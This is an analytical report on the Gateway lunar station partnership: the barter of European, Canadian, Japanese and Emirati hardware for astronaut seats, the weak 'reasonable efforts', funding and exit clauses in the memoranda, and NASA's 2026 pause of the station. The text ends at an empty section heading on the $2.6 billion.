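# Artemis and Lunar Gateway hardware-for-seats deals: what allies are exposed to when the United States cancels

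## How Artemis and Gateway were meant to work, and why partners paid in hardware

Artemis is the programme through which NASA, the US space agency, plans to return astronauts to the Moon, where nobody has walked since 1972. Its missions are numbered Artemis I, II, III and so on. Gateway was to be a small NASA-led space station in orbit around the Moon, where crews on the later missions would stop on their way to the surface and back. Europe, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to build parts of the station, and Europe also builds part of Orion, the ship that carries the astronauts. In return, NASA promised them seats, meaning flights for their own astronauts (the agreements call these "crew opportunities"). On 24 March 2026, NASA paused Gateway to build a base on the lunar surface instead. By then, a manufacturer had been under contract to Canada's space agency for more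 than five years.

### The planned trip to the Moon

Artemis uses several vehicles to take a crew to the lunar surface. In NASA's *Artemis Plan* (2020), a heavy rocket called the Space Launch System launches Orion with a crew of up to four. Orion's European-built service module, which sits behind the crew capsule, supplies propulsion, power, air and water. The Congressional Research Service's *Artemis* (2020) explains that Orion can reach lunar orbit but cannot land, so the crew must transfer there to a separate lander for the descent and the climb back up. NASA buys the lander from private companies.

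That change was eventually to happen at Gateway. For the first landing, which NASA then planned for 2024 on Artemis III, the lander could dock directly to Orion, and a stop at the station was optional. On later missions, crews would routinely arrive at Gateway, live and do research there, and take the lander down from it. *ESA Formally Agrees to Gateway Partnership* (2020), a news report on the European signing, records NASA's position at the time that the 2024 landing did not need Gateway, which was for the "sustainable" phase afterwards. So even in the original plan, the partners' station parts were for a stop that NASA could leave out, whereas Orion could not fly without its European service module.

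Four years later the plan was more specific. *Artemis Programs* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes Artemis IV, the first mission that was to use the station. The crew would arrive in Orion and help attach a new living module. They would then move into the lander, go down to the surface, return to Gateway and ride home in Orion. The station would follow a one-week orbit, balanced between the gravity of the Earth and the Moon, from which landers can reach the lunar poles.

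### Gateway's parts and their builders

The list below follows NASA's *Gateway Space Station*, a web page that the agency wrote before the pause.

| Part | Purpose | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Power and Propulsion Element | Solar power, steering, radio link to Earth | NASA, through the US company Maxar |
| HALO (Habitation and Logistics Outpost) | First living quarters, docking ports, command centre | NASA, through the US company Northrop Grumman |
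| Lunar I-Hab | Second living module | European Space Agency (ESA), with life support from Japan |
| Lunar View | Refuelling, storage, windows | ESA |
| Lunar Link | Communications between the station and the surface | ESA |
| Canadarm3 | Robotic arm for repairs, inspection and catching visiting craft | Canada |
| Batteries | Power storage for HALO, Lunar I-Hab and Lunar View | Japan |
| Crew and Science Airlock | Passage for astronauts and experiments into open space | UAE |
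| Cargo deliveries | Food, supplies, experiments | NASA, through SpaceX; Japan, with its HTV-XG spacecraft |

The completed Gateway would have been about one-sixth the size of the International Space Station. GAO counts three American elements in the initial configuration and four more from the partners in the completed one. NASA estimated that developing and launching its own first two modules would cost $5.3 billion, and expected to spend over $7 billion building and operating Gateway between 2018 and 2029.

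The large partner modules could not get to the Moon on their own. Lunar I-Hab was to share a rocket with the crew of Artemis IV, Lunar View with the crew of Artemis V, and the airlock with the crew of Artemis VI, and each had to dock to hardware already in place. A European or Emirati module was therefore useful only if the United States built the core of the station, launched it on time and kept flying that rocket. The schedule had slipped well before anyone in Washington proposed to cancel. The Government of Japan and NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding*, one of the agreements that divide up the work on Gateway, set a 2025 target for delivering the second living module, but by 2024 NASA was planning it for September 2028 at the earliest.

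### Payment in parts

The partners were to get their seats by barter, exchanging hardware or services for other services, with no money passing between the agencies. NASA normally works with foreign governments this way. *NPD 1360.2B*, a standing NASA policy directive, refers to "no-exchange-of-funds cooperation", in which each partner funds its own part.

Canada signed its Gateway agreement in November 2020, and a month later the Canadian Space Agency gave the Canadian company MDA a contract to build Canadarm3. Canada spends its public money at a Canadian company, Canadarm3 goes to the station, and NASA flies Canadian astronauts in return. Europe's arrangement is similar. ESA secured funding in November 2019 and chose Thales Alenia Space, a Franco-Italian manufacturer, as the main contractor for its two modules.

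The practice of paying in hardware comes from the International Space Station. *Structuring Future International Cooperation*, by Cline, Finarelli and colleagues, all insiders from the American, Canadian and European sides of that programme, describes how it took hold. Each partner owed NASA a share of the station's common running costs (12.8 per cent for Japan), and Europe and Japan also needed launches for their laboratories. The negotiators expected legislatures to object to sending cash abroad, so they stated an intention to keep such payments to a minimum and allowed the partners to exchange goods and services instead. For example, NASA agreed to launch ESA's Columbus laboratory on the Space Shuttle, and in exchange ESA paid European companies to build two of the station's connecting modules, called nodes, and handed them over to NASA.

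Building hardware in exchange for seats lets a partner government support jobs and skills at home, and its voters can watch their own astronauts fly. When ESA signed up to Gateway, its then director general, Jan Wörner, wrote that Europe was going "not only with equipment, but also with European astronauts". Seats are also hard to get any other way, because none of the four Gateway partners can launch its own astronauts today. Europe planned its own crewed spaceplane, Hermes, but dropped it, which left the International Space Station as its only human spaceflight programme.

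NASA gets hardware it does not have to fund. The two nodes cost the American station budget nothing, and at Gateway the partners were to supply a second living module, a refuelling module, an arm and an airlock on similar terms. At first, NASA wanted to limit how far it relied on partners. When the United States invited allies to join a space station in the 1980s, it asked them for enhancements and kept their contributions off the critical path, the parts its own mission could not go ahead without. It soon made an exception for Canada's robotic arm. Then in 1993 Congress nearly cancelled the station, and the United States brought in Russia, partly to offset its own costs. Cline and colleagues observe that Russia's place on the critical path gave it the leverage to bargain hard.

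Barter has two weaknesses that are easy to overlook while every partner is delivering. First, the exchange has no price. The station partners agreed on swaps that both sides could accept as roughly equal, without matching them dollar for dollar, so if NASA later withdraws its half of such a swap, there is no agreed sum for it to refund. Second, credit earned in one programme may not be usable in another. All the station barters had stayed within the station programme when Cline and colleagues wrote, and they argued that agencies would also need ways to trade across programmes. A partner that has earned a flight to Gateway has a clear claim to that flight, but it would have to negotiate what the claim is worth for a trip elsewhere.

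### The link to the space station agreement

Gateway's legal basis also comes from the International Space Station. In 1998 the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and ESA member states signed an intergovernmental agreement on the station, supplemented by separate memoranda between NASA and each partner. The agreement allows for the station's "evolution", and the Gateway memoranda rely on this. Article 2 of the Government of Japan and NASA memorandum treats Gateway as an addition to the existing station, although it would be some 240,000 miles away. Most of the 1998 terms therefore apply to Gateway, but several articles, including the main ones on funding and transport, do not. The same memorandum assigns a crew airlock to Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, for delivery in 2028, but Roscosmos had only "expressed interest" by September 2020 and never joined. According to *NASA Rolls Out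 New Moon Plan* (2026), a news report on the pause, Gateway began as a way to hold the station partnership together after the old station closed, and this aim continued without Russia after it invaded Ukraine. The UAE, which is not a party to the 1998 agreement, took on the airlock in 2024 under a separate arrangement.

### From the 2020 agreements to December 2026

- 27 October 2020: ESA and NASA sign the European memorandum, which comes with three flights to Gateway for European astronauts.
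- November 2020: Canada signs.
- December 2020: Japan signs.
- November 2022: Artemis I flies around the Moon without a crew, a test that GAO's *NASA Artemis Programs* (2025) counts as a success.
- January 2024: The UAE agrees to build the airlock, in return for one flight to the station.
- May 2025: The White House proposes cancelling Gateway in its budget request, the president's yearly spending proposal, which has no force until Congress passes appropriations. Payload's *International Partners Wrestle with Skinny Budget Fallout* lists Europe, Japan, Canada and the UAE among those affected.
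- Summer 2025: Congress provides $2.6 billion to finish Gateway.
- 27 February 2026: NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, turns Artemis III from a Moon landing into a test flight in Earth orbit, due in 2027.
- 24 March 2026: NASA announces that it will "pause Gateway in its current form" and reuse what hardware it can.
- 1 April 2026: Artemis II launches on a flight around the Moon, a success that Novaspace's *The End of Gateway?* (2026) sets against the loss of the station a week earlier. One of the crew is a Canadian, Jeremy Hansen.
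- 9 June 2026: NASA names the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano as pilot of Artemis III. He is the first European on an Artemis crew, according to Space Daily's *On June 9, 2026, NASA named Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano as pilot* (2026).
- 15 September 2026: Isaacman says that Italy has committed over $5 billion to a habitat for the Moon base and will get two astronauts to the surface in return, as reported by Parsonson (2026), in *Italy to Spend Over $5 Billion to Send Two Astronauts*.
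- 10 November 2026: Canada is still weighing what to do with Canadarm3, reports Boucher (2026), in *NASA updates Moon Base CLPS program as Canada weighs Canadarm3’s future*.
- 5 December 2026: ESA prepares to ask its member states, who meet in Rome on 15 December, to redirect €260 million that US decisions have freed up in three of its exploration programmes. The figure comes from Parsonson (2026), in *ESA to Redirect €260M From Existing Programmes to Fund New Exploration Projects*.

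Gateway's older partners had already faced this kind of risk on the International Space Station. When Cline and colleagues wrote about the station, its partners were disputing a unilateral US decision to reduce its capabilities for budget reasons. They also pointed out that such programmes run for longer than the governments that start them stay in office. After the pause, ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, asked of Europe, "Do we pilot, or are we merely passengers?" (quoted in Jones (2026), *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy*). Most US allies cannot afford to lead in space or in other expensive technologies. If Washington offered them a share in a US-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, in exchange for a contribution, they would be joining as Gateway's partners did. They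 would therefore face the same question of what a contributor holds when the lead country changes its mind.

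## What the Gateway agreements promise and what they leave open

Europe, Japan and Canada each have a Gateway memorandum setting out who builds what for the station and on what terms. Under the Japanese and Canadian memoranda, NASA must make reasonable efforts to build Gateway while it has the money, and must hold talks with the partner if it changes its plans. It has no duty to finish the station or to repay a partner whose hardware no longer has a station to go to.

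### Three agreements from one template

The memorandum between NASA and the Government of Japan has 24 articles. Canada's, published in the Canada Treaty Series as *Memorandum of Understanding concerning Cooperation on the Civil Lunar Gateway* (2023), has the same 24 in the same order, and most of the clauses match almost word for word. SpaceQ, a Canadian space news site, obtained the European text through a freedom of information request to NASA. That text has 23 articles, and its provisions on the station's parts, target dates, robotics and crew transport agree with the other two as far as SpaceQ describes them. SpaceQ does not cover effort, funding or exit. Europe's terms on those points are probably similar, since NASA signed all three agreements between October and December 2020, but the clauses discussed below are from the Japanese and Canadian texts.

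The partners had good reason to treat these documents as commitments, but the binding clauses require little. ESA said publicly that its memorandum "creates a legally binding framework", and the agreement appears in an official American treaty series as the US State Department's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Cooperation on the Civil Lunar Gateway* (2020).

### A duty to try, while the money lasts

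Article 7 lists the tasks that each party "shall use reasonable efforts" to carry out. NASA is to manage the programme, launch and assemble its own modules, train crews and provide flights for partner astronauts. The partner is to build, test, maintain and operate its own hardware. NASA's commitment to provide the flights is therefore no stronger than its commitment to its other listed tasks, although Canada's agreement specifies its flights and Japan's leaves them to later arrangements.

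Neither memorandum defines "reasonable efforts". In ordinary contract language, the phrase commits a party to a genuine attempt without guaranteeing the result. If NASA worked steadily on Gateway and the station still came ten years late, Japan would have little ground for claiming that NASA had breached the agreement. Article 6 gives dates only as "target milestones", and Article 5 allows the list of parts to change as design and development proceed. Under the same terms, the partners could also deliver late without a breach.

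Article 17.2 then makes each party's ability to carry out its obligations subject to "the availability of appropriated funds". On the American side, these are funds that Congress has made available by law. If Congress provides nothing for Gateway, NASA can stop work without breaching the agreement. Article 17.3 requires NASA to notify the partner promptly and consult.

Article 17.2 gives the partners one possible argument. Each party also undertakes to make reasonable efforts to get its funding approved, and a government that asks its legislature for no money is hardly doing that. Canada could press this point harder than Japan because its agreement is with the United States government, which includes the White House, whereas Japan's is with NASA, which does not decide what the president proposes. However, the duty applies only "consistent with" each party's funding procedures, and American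 procedure leaves the president free to propose cuts. Canada's agreement also leaves most of the implementation to the two space agencies. The argument would be useful in a negotiation but seems unlikely to win a legal case. A partner would have a better case if NASA stopped work that Congress had already funded, since NASA could not then plead a lack of funds.

The International Space Station partners made a slightly stronger promise to seek funding than the Gateway partners did. Article 15.2 of the 1998 station agreement, reprinted as a schedule to Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), has each partner make its "best efforts" to obtain funds. The Gateway memoranda set aside the first four paragraphs of Article 15 and require "reasonable efforts" instead. Lawyers disagree about how much the two phrases differ, but "reasonable" is certainly not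 the stricter one. The fifth paragraph, on barter, still applies, so Gateway keeps the station's method of payment.

### Boards that NASA chairs

Three boards make day-to-day decisions. The lowest, the Gateway Program Control Board, manages requirements, detailed schedules and delivery dates. Above it, the Multilateral Program Board oversees the main milestones and the order of assembly, and deals with major changes that affect partners. The Multilateral Coordination Board, at the top, hears appeals. Every partner has a representative on each board, and NASA chairs all three.

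Suppose NASA wanted to delay a module containing Japanese equipment, and Japan objected. The control board's members should first seek consensus. If they found none, the NASA chair could decide. Japan could appeal to the program board and then to the coordination board, but at each level a NASA official could again decide if there were no consensus.

There are a few exceptions. All partners must agree before anyone outside the partnership may use the station. Under the Japanese text, a board that cannot agree on an experiment involving human subjects sends the plan back for changes. Canada chairs the forum on robotics. A partner that appeals a decision of the top board may decline to carry it out on its own hardware until the dispute is over, unless the matter concerns safety or real-time operations, or the refusal would seriously harm the other partners. These rights let a partner refuse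 to do something or keep someone out, but they don't let it make NASA build or launch anything.

A clause in Article 8.1 looks more protective. Under it, decisions made through these management processes may not modify a party's commitments and responsibilities without that party's consent. NASA's programme managers could not, for example, use the chair's casting power to make Japan supply a module it had never agreed to build.

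The clause does not protect against a loss of funding. It covers only decisions made through the boards, and the president and Congress make theirs elsewhere. A budget cut also need not modify NASA's commitment, because NASA promised from the start to make reasonable efforts within its available funds. If those funds fall to zero, the commitment is unchanged but requires no construction for the time being. Article 24 separately covers a party that changes its own participation. The other party has a right to be consulted, but its consent is not required.

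### Changing course and leaving

Each memorandum has provisions for a party that wants to reduce its participation and for one that wants to withdraw. Article 24.3 of the Japanese text and Article 24.4 of the Canadian text cover the first case, and apply when a party modifies its participation in a way that significantly affects the other's ability to fulfil its responsibilities. The two parties must then consult and try to limit the damage, which must include "appropriate recognition" of work the affected party has already done.

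This clause applies when a partner's ability to do its own job is harmed, and it does not mention the benefits the partner expected in return. It would clearly apply if NASA dropped the station, because Canada could no longer operate an arm there. But if NASA kept the station and withdrew a Canadian astronaut's flight, Canada could still operate the arm, so on a literal reading the clause would not apply. Neither text sets a sum, formula or deadline, or explains what "recognition" means. It could be credit towards a later barter or only a formal acknowledgement. Since the original exchange had no price either, the two sides would have to value the work from scratch, when one of them no longer had a reason to want it.

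The second provision (Article 24.4 for Japan, 24.5 for Canada) lets either side end the agreement. What follows depends on who is leaving.

| | If the partner leaves | If the American side leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least one year, in writing | At least one year, in writing |
| Hardware | The partner transfers to NASA the parts that the programme needs in order to continue | NASA transfers nothing |
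| Supporting items | The partner supplies drawings, software, spares, tooling, test equipment and anything else necessary that NASA requests | NASA supplies nothing |
| Limiting the harm | The partner must "endeavor" to minimise it | NASA must "endeavor" to minimise it, and may propose other joint work that uses the partner's hardware |
| Consultation | Compulsory, and must include "appropriate recognition" of the transfer | Compulsory, with no mention of recognition |

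There is a practical case for treating the two sides differently. If Japan had left, Gateway could have continued as long as someone else could finish the Japanese equipment, and the other partners' investments would have depended on Gateway continuing. If NASA had left, the programme would have ended, because none of the partners could have run the station alone. An American module would have been of little use to them.

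Even so, a partner that starts to doubt Washington is in an awkward position. It cannot leave early and keep all its hardware, because a partner that withdraws must hand over whatever the programme needs. If it stays, it keeps spending money on equipment designed for one station. Economists call this problem "hold-up", meaning that a party's bargaining position weakens once it has spent money that is useful only within one relationship. NASA faces much less of this risk, because it is entitled to the unfinished parts and the means to complete them if a partner leaves.

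Canada had better withdrawal terms under the 1998 station agreement than it has under the Gateway one. Article 28.3 required a departing Canada to hand over its hardware, drawings and tooling, but the two governments were to negotiate a withdrawal agreement under which the United States would pay "adequate compensation" for the transfer. The Gateway text keeps the duty to hand over almost word for word, but replaces "adequate compensation" with "appropriate recognition". The duty is new for Japan. The 1998 agreement imposed it only on Canada, because it treated Canada's robotics as an essential part of the station. A departing Japan had only to try to agree terms with the other partners.

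The clause on NASA's own departure is even weaker. The memorandum lists recognition among the consequences of a modification or a partner's exit, but not of NASA's exit. On paper, a partner therefore has a firmer claim when NASA changes its role in Gateway than when NASA gives formal notice and leaves. The closest thing to a remedy after NASA leaves is that it "may" propose other joint work under a separate arrangement, outside the memorandum.

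A partner would have to negotiate any such arrangement almost from scratch, because the memoranda cover only the station and what happens on it. ESA said publicly in 2020 that its agreement did not cover activities on the lunar surface, which would need future agreements. The Japanese and Canadian memoranda mention missions beyond Gateway, but they require NASA to collaborate on them only as the parties later agree. After the pause, ESA's Josef Aschbacher said he would need to "sit down with the administrator" and negotiate how Europe's Gateway seats could be used on the surface, according to The Standard's *Europe to negotiate with NASA on lunar missions*.

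American companies with Gateway contracts are better protected than the foreign partners. US procurement rules let the government end a contract for its own convenience but provide for a settlement that covers the contractor's work so far. Turner (2026), writing in a trade newsletter, points out that those rules do not apply to the foreign partners and concludes that "renegotiation is the only path" open to them. That is slightly overstated, because the memoranda have their own termination clauses, though these also lead to negotiation.

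### What the partner still owns

Each party owns the parts it provides (Article 5.3) and the inventions it makes on its own (Article 16.2), so a partner keeps its hardware and designs if NASA cancels. Its investment may still be stranded, meaning that someone else's decision has removed the intended use of what it paid for. How much the partner can recover depends on the hardware's salvage value, which is its worth in its next best use minus the cost of converting it.

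The memoranda can reduce that value. Under Article 19.4, a partner may use goods supplied by NASA, and technical data NASA has marked as proprietary or export-controlled, only for the purposes of the memorandum. When the activities end, it must return or dispose of them as NASA directs. These rules still apply after the agreement ends. NASA normally places no such restrictions on the data needed to connect one part to another, so the partner's own designs may be largely unaffected. But if a module contains American components, or if its engineers relied on marked American data, the partner may need US permission to repurpose it. The same restrictions apply to Japanese or Canadian goods and marked data that NASA holds.

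### Where a dispute ends

Suppose Japan believed that NASA had not made reasonable efforts. Article 21 sets out where it could take the complaint:

1. Japan's and NASA's members of the control board try to settle the question, followed if necessary by their members of the program board.
2. Either side may refer it to their members of the coordination board.
3. Either side may then refer it to the head of NASA and Japan's science minister. For Canada, the president of the Canadian Space Agency takes the minister's place.
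4. If they fail, either side may pursue the matter under the 1998 station agreement.

Up to this point, officials of the two sides settle the dispute themselves. The 1998 agreement adds talks between governments, which a partner must join promptly if another requests them. If the talks fail, Article 23.4 lets the partners concerned take the matter to arbitration, mediation or a similar procedure, but only one that they have agreed on. Neither the memoranda nor the 1998 agreement gives a court or standing tribunal the power to hear the case, so a panel could award compensation only if the United States had first agreed to give it that power.

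If Washington consented, the partner would still need to show a breach. NASA could answer that its efforts were reasonable, or that the money had run out. If it had given a year's notice and held the required talks, it could say it had used its right to leave.

The partner might also have given up its claim in advance. Under Article 16 of the 1998 agreement, which also applies to Gateway, the partner states waive claims against one another for damage arising from their space activities. Such waivers exist mainly to prevent lawsuits after an accident, and a partner could reasonably argue that this one does not cover a cancelled programme. However, the wording is broad. Damage includes lost revenue and loss of use of property, and the activities include design and manufacture on the ground. The waiver applies "whatever the legal basis" of the claim. It makes exceptions for wilful misconduct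 and intellectual property, among other things, but not for a general failure to carry out the agreement.

Partner states must also have their contractors waive such claims against the other partners, which makes it harder for a European or Canadian manufacturer to pursue NASA for lost business. The waiver does not cover claims between a partner and its own contractors. When an American decision makes a foreign contract pointless, the manufacturer has to seek payment from its own space agency, which has no clear way to recover the money from the United States.

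### Canada's treaty

Canada gave its agreement a more formal status than Japan did. The agreement is between the Canadian and US governments, and it came into force on 21 December 2022, after each had notified the other that it had completed its domestic procedures. Canada then published it as a treaty. This status makes the agreement harder to dismiss as an understanding between two agencies, and a clear breach by the United States would violate an obligation to Canada under international law.

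None of this changed the obligations. The Canadian text has the same "reasonable efforts" wording, dependence on appropriated funds, NASA chair and dispute process. Its exit terms match Japan's, but the article numbers are one higher because Canada added a paragraph on applying the agreement provisionally before it came into force.

That extra paragraph gave Canada little security while it waited for the treaty to come into force. If the two governments chose to apply it early, either could stop by notifying the other, without the year's notice that full termination requires. By the time the treaty took effect, MDA had been doing early work on Canadarm3 under contract for two years.

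### Why the partners accepted these terms

NASA could not have promised much more about money on its own authority. The Anti-Deficiency Act generally forbids federal agencies to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. NASA's sample clause for agreements in which each side pays its own costs cites the Act and makes all activities subject to the availability of funds. Congress would have had to authorise an unconditional promise to finish Gateway or to refund its partners.

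The partners' parliaments also wanted to keep control of their budgets. When France signed the 1998 station agreement, it declared that its contribution to common running costs could not exceed the amount set by its national budget procedure. *Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, the Verdragenbank, records the declaration. Article 17.2 gives Japan and Canada a similar freedom at Gateway. A government that insisted on a firm American commitment would have had to make one in return, to a programme likely to last through several of its own parliaments.

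Looser terms also made it easier to sign quickly. According to the same Dutch database, the 1998 agreement took more than three years to come into force for the United States, Japan, Russia and Canada, and over seven for most of the European signatories. The European and Japanese Gateway memoranda took effect on the day of the last signature, partly because they built on the 1998 agreement and did not need every country to ratify them. A promise of compensation, however, would probably have required legislative approval. The space station is also evidence that loose terms can be good enough. Its funding clause had the same escape route, and the partnership had still lasted more than twenty years when the Gateway negotiations began.

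These are good reasons for flexibility, but identical clauses do not expose the two sides equally. If Canada's Parliament had refused to pay for Canadarm3, NASA would have needed another arm, but when the United States stops building Gateway, Canada has no station to attach its arm to. The need for appropriations explains why NASA could not promise cash, but not why the memoranda set no method for valuing a partner's work in kind, for example as credit towards a seat on another mission.

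## How the United States proposed cancelling Gateway in 2025 and paused it in 2026

The White House proposed ending Gateway on 2 May 2025. Two months later Congress voted $2.6 billion to finish the station, but NASA paused it in March 2026. The agreements let NASA stop work if Congress provides no money, but NASA had more than a billion dollars available for Gateway when it stopped.

### The request of May 2025

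The White House asked Congress for $18.8 billion for NASA in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, down from about $24.8 billion the year before, according to Spaceflight Now's *Proposed 24 percent cut to NASA budget eliminates key Artemis architecture*. The request would have ended Gateway and retired the Space Launch System (SLS) and Orion after Artemis III. The White House mainly criticized SLS, which it said cost $4 billion per launch and was 140 per cent over budget. NASA would have bought later flights to the Moon from private companies.

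Most of the proposed cuts were to science, technology and the International Space Station, while spending on human exploration would have risen. In a summary from the end of May, NASA (2025) requested $8.3 billion for exploration, up from $7.7 billion, including more than $1 billion for new Mars technology. It requested $2.0 billion for SLS and $1.4 billion for Orion to fly Artemis II and III, and $304 million for "an orderly closeout" of Gateway. The administration was therefore proposing to move money within exploration from Gateway to Mars and commercial transport.

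The closeout money was for "the U.S. Gateway elements", since the partners own their parts and NASA could not cancel those. *Moon Monday #227*, an issue of jatan.space's newsletter on lunar exploration, reported that NASA planned to close its own contracts while companies and foreign partners looked for other uses for the hardware. It noted that the partners would have to decide by themselves what to do with parts they had already built or started. Europe would also have lost its other role in Artemis, because its service module would not be needed without Orion.

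The request could not do any of this without Congress. Each year, the president proposes a budget, and the House and Senate appropriations committees then write their own spending bills, including one that covers NASA. Both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it before NASA can spend the money. If they are late, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps spending at roughly the previous level. Congress also passes authorization acts, which set NASA's tasks and policies but provide no money.

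After Congress votes on funding, the White House can influence spending again. Its budget office releases the money in portions, and NASA, whose head the president appoints, commits (or "obligates") it to particular contracts.

In May 2025, the partners took comfort from the fact that the budget was not final. The Space Review's *Budget cuts and the fraying of international partnerships* (2025) quotes ESA's Josef Aschbacher calling it "still very much a work in progress". Walther Pelzer, head of the German Space Agency, said his agency would keep to its plans until there was a final budget. They had some grounds for optimism, because the White House had repeatedly tried to abolish NASA's education programmes in Trump's first term and Congress refused each time.

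American industry was divided over the request. The Coalition for Deep Space Exploration, whose members include Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, called it "deeply concerning". The Commercial Space Federation, which represents more of the newer companies, welcomed a shift to commercial transport but opposed the cuts to science and technology.

### Congress votes to finish the station

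Congress responded through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that took effect on 4 July 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees NASA, added a section giving the agency almost $10 billion on top of its yearly appropriation. The Congressional Research Service's *NASA Appropriations and Authorizations* (2026) lists this money separately.

The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's online legislation archive as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 40005* (2025), provides $2.6 billion to meet an existing legal requirement using the "program of record" known as Gateway when the law took effect. NASA must obligate at least $750 million of this for each of the fiscal years 2026, 2027 and 2028, and all of it by 30 September 2029. The same section provides $4.1 billion for the SLS rockets of Artemis IV and V, so Congress also rejected the plan to retire the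 rocket after Artemis III.

This wording ties the money to one programme. It identifies Gateway by the name in use on a particular day, so NASA could not spend the money on a Moon base by calling the base "Gateway". But the section sets no launch date for the station and no penalty for missing the yearly minimums. It also does not mention the foreign partners, so it gives them no claim of their own to the money.

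The White House budget office released the first portion before the pause. OpenOMB's *Exploration*, a public copy of the office's record from that time, lists $1.1 billion for Gateway in 2026, which matches the first $750 million plus the $350 million with looser timing. The office held back the rest for 2027 and 2028, as the law allowed.

Early in 2026, Congress also passed NASA's regular appropriation for the year, at $24.4 billion. Congress had now rejected the White House's plans twice, so a partner could reasonably have concluded that the danger of cancellation was over. In July 2025, Spaceflight Now's *Republican-backed reconciliation bill passes, includes funding for ISS, Artemis programs* (2025) had reported that Gateway's first two modules would launch together in December 2027 at the earliest.

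### February and March 2026

The administration had meanwhile shifted its priorities to the lunar surface. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order calling for the first parts of a permanent lunar outpost by 2030, according to Starlust's *Breaking down the NASA Authorization Act of 2026*. Jared Isaacman became NASA's administrator that month.

On 27 February 2026, Isaacman turned Artemis III into a test flight in Earth orbit and moved the first landing to Artemis IV, with a second on Artemis V, both in 2028. He also cancelled a more powerful upper stage that Boeing was developing for SLS. SLS needed that stage to carry a Gateway module and a crew on the same flight, which was how Europe's and the UAE's modules were all due to travel. Those modules therefore lost their planned transport to the Moon almost a month before NASA paused the station.

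The Senate Commerce Committee quickly went along with these changes. A 2010 law, written largely by the committee, required the upgraded rocket, and an early draft of the committee's new NASA authorization bill still included it. The committee had removed the upgrade by the time it unanimously approved the bill on 4 March, five days after Isaacman's announcement. *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026), a news report on the vote, says the bill also directs NASA to build a permanently crewed Moon base "as soon as practicable".

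Isaacman announced the pause on 24 March at NASA's Ignition event in Washington. NASA would build the lunar base in three phases over about a decade, at $10 billion each, spending $20 billion in the first seven years. It planned up to 30 robotic landings, starting in 2027, to deliver equipment. Isaacman was careful to call Gateway paused and said NASA could return to it later. The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026), a summary by an American group that campaigns for space exploration, describes the pause as indefinite.

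In a statement quoted by ScienceAlert, Isaacman said that NASA would reuse suitable equipment and "leverage international partner commitments" for work on the lunar surface. The partners had made those commitments for Gateway, and the memoranda cover only the station, so both what the partners provide and what they receive in return would need new agreements.

### How much notice the partners had

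The partners had known for almost eleven months that the White House wanted to end Gateway. In May 2025, a NASA spokeswoman told Spaceflight Now that the agency had "informed our international partners impacted by this budget proposal" and would keep the discussions private. She did not say whether NASA had told them before the White House published the request. A few days later, many of the world's space agencies met at an exploration conference in New Delhi. The Space Review reported that NASA sent no senior officials, so the partners discussed the cuts in public without hearing from the agency.

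They had much less notice of the actual decision. Aschbacher said on 19 March 2026, five days before the announcement, that NASA had not briefed him on its new plans. ESA published a new "blueprint" for Gateway that same week, although rumours about the station were already circulating. Aschbacher attended the Washington event, and the next day ESA said it was consulting its member states, partners and European industry about what the news meant.

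Isaacman described his approach as "no surprises" and said he had held many discussions with industry and Congress. *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan*, which reports both this remark and Aschbacher's, says it is less clear how much notice the foreign partners got. NASA may have briefed ESA in the last few days, and it may have told Canada, Japan or the UAE earlier. But ESA's head did not know the plan in the week before NASA announced it, even though Europe was to supply more of Gateway's modules than any other partner. This suggests that Europe had no real part in the decision.

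### NASA's reasons

NASA had a good case for changing the plan, starting with the orbit. Orion's service module does not have enough propulsion to take it to a low orbit around the Moon and back. The Space Review's *Three steps forward but one step back*, an essay in favour of the new plan, argues that Gateway existed mainly for this reason. SpaceX and Blue Origin, the companies building the landers, told NASA they did not prefer the station's orbit. Lori Glaze, who was running NASA's exploration systems, said some other orbits would give crews more frequent chances to abort a mission and more choice about where and when to land. NASA had presented Gateway largely as a stop on the way to the surface, so the case for the station was much weaker if the landers did better without that stop.

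Gateway was also well behind schedule, and in 2024 GAO raised concerns about how NASA was managing the weight of the first two modules. DW quoted Isaacman as citing "very real hardware and schedule challenges" at the Ignition event, and also reported that contractors had already built much of the station. Delays and faults are a reason to stop only if fixing them would cost more than the finished station would be worth, and Isaacman's brief remark is not enough to show that.

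NASA's budget had been flat at roughly $25 billion a year since 2023, so it was shrinking after inflation. Building a station and a base at the same time would have been difficult. But "we have a lot of resources at NASA," Isaacman told Bloomberg TV. "We just need to move them." Bloomberg's *NASA’s Isaacman Says Agency Confident It Has Funds for Moon Base* (2026) reports that he meant to take some of the money from Gateway. Congress had provided that money only for Gateway, on top of NASA's regular budget, so he would need Congress's permission to spend it on a base.

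Another factor was China, which plans to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. NASA had said since 2020 that its own first landing did not need Gateway. If the United States' priority is to land before China, Gateway is an obvious program to cut, because its staff and funding do little to bring the landing forward.

Several influential people supported the new approach. Scott Pace, who ran the White House's National Space Council when Artemis began, called it "terrific" and said some of the changes were overdue. He added that the companies still had to demonstrate their landers and spacesuits, and that NASA needed to provide more detail and cost estimates. Senator Jerry Moran, who chairs the subcommittee that funds NASA, posted a supportive message. So did Cruz, who had put the Gateway money into law less than nine months earlier, though his post did not mention Gateway.

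Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, was more reserved, saying she wanted to examine the effects on other programmes. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause left partners and companies "scrambling to adjust".

The Space Review essay praises the end of Gateway but objects to a separate NASA proposal to change the rules for companies building private space stations. Those companies had raised billions of dollars to pursue a goal NASA had set, and the essay argues that undermining them would damage NASA's reputation as a reliable partner. The same argument applies to the Gateway partners, who had also spent years working towards a goal set by NASA, but the essay does not consider them. NASA's reasons justify changing the plan, but they do not explain why the partners heard about the change so late or why they should pay for the hardware they had built for the old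 plan.

### What became of the $2.6 billion

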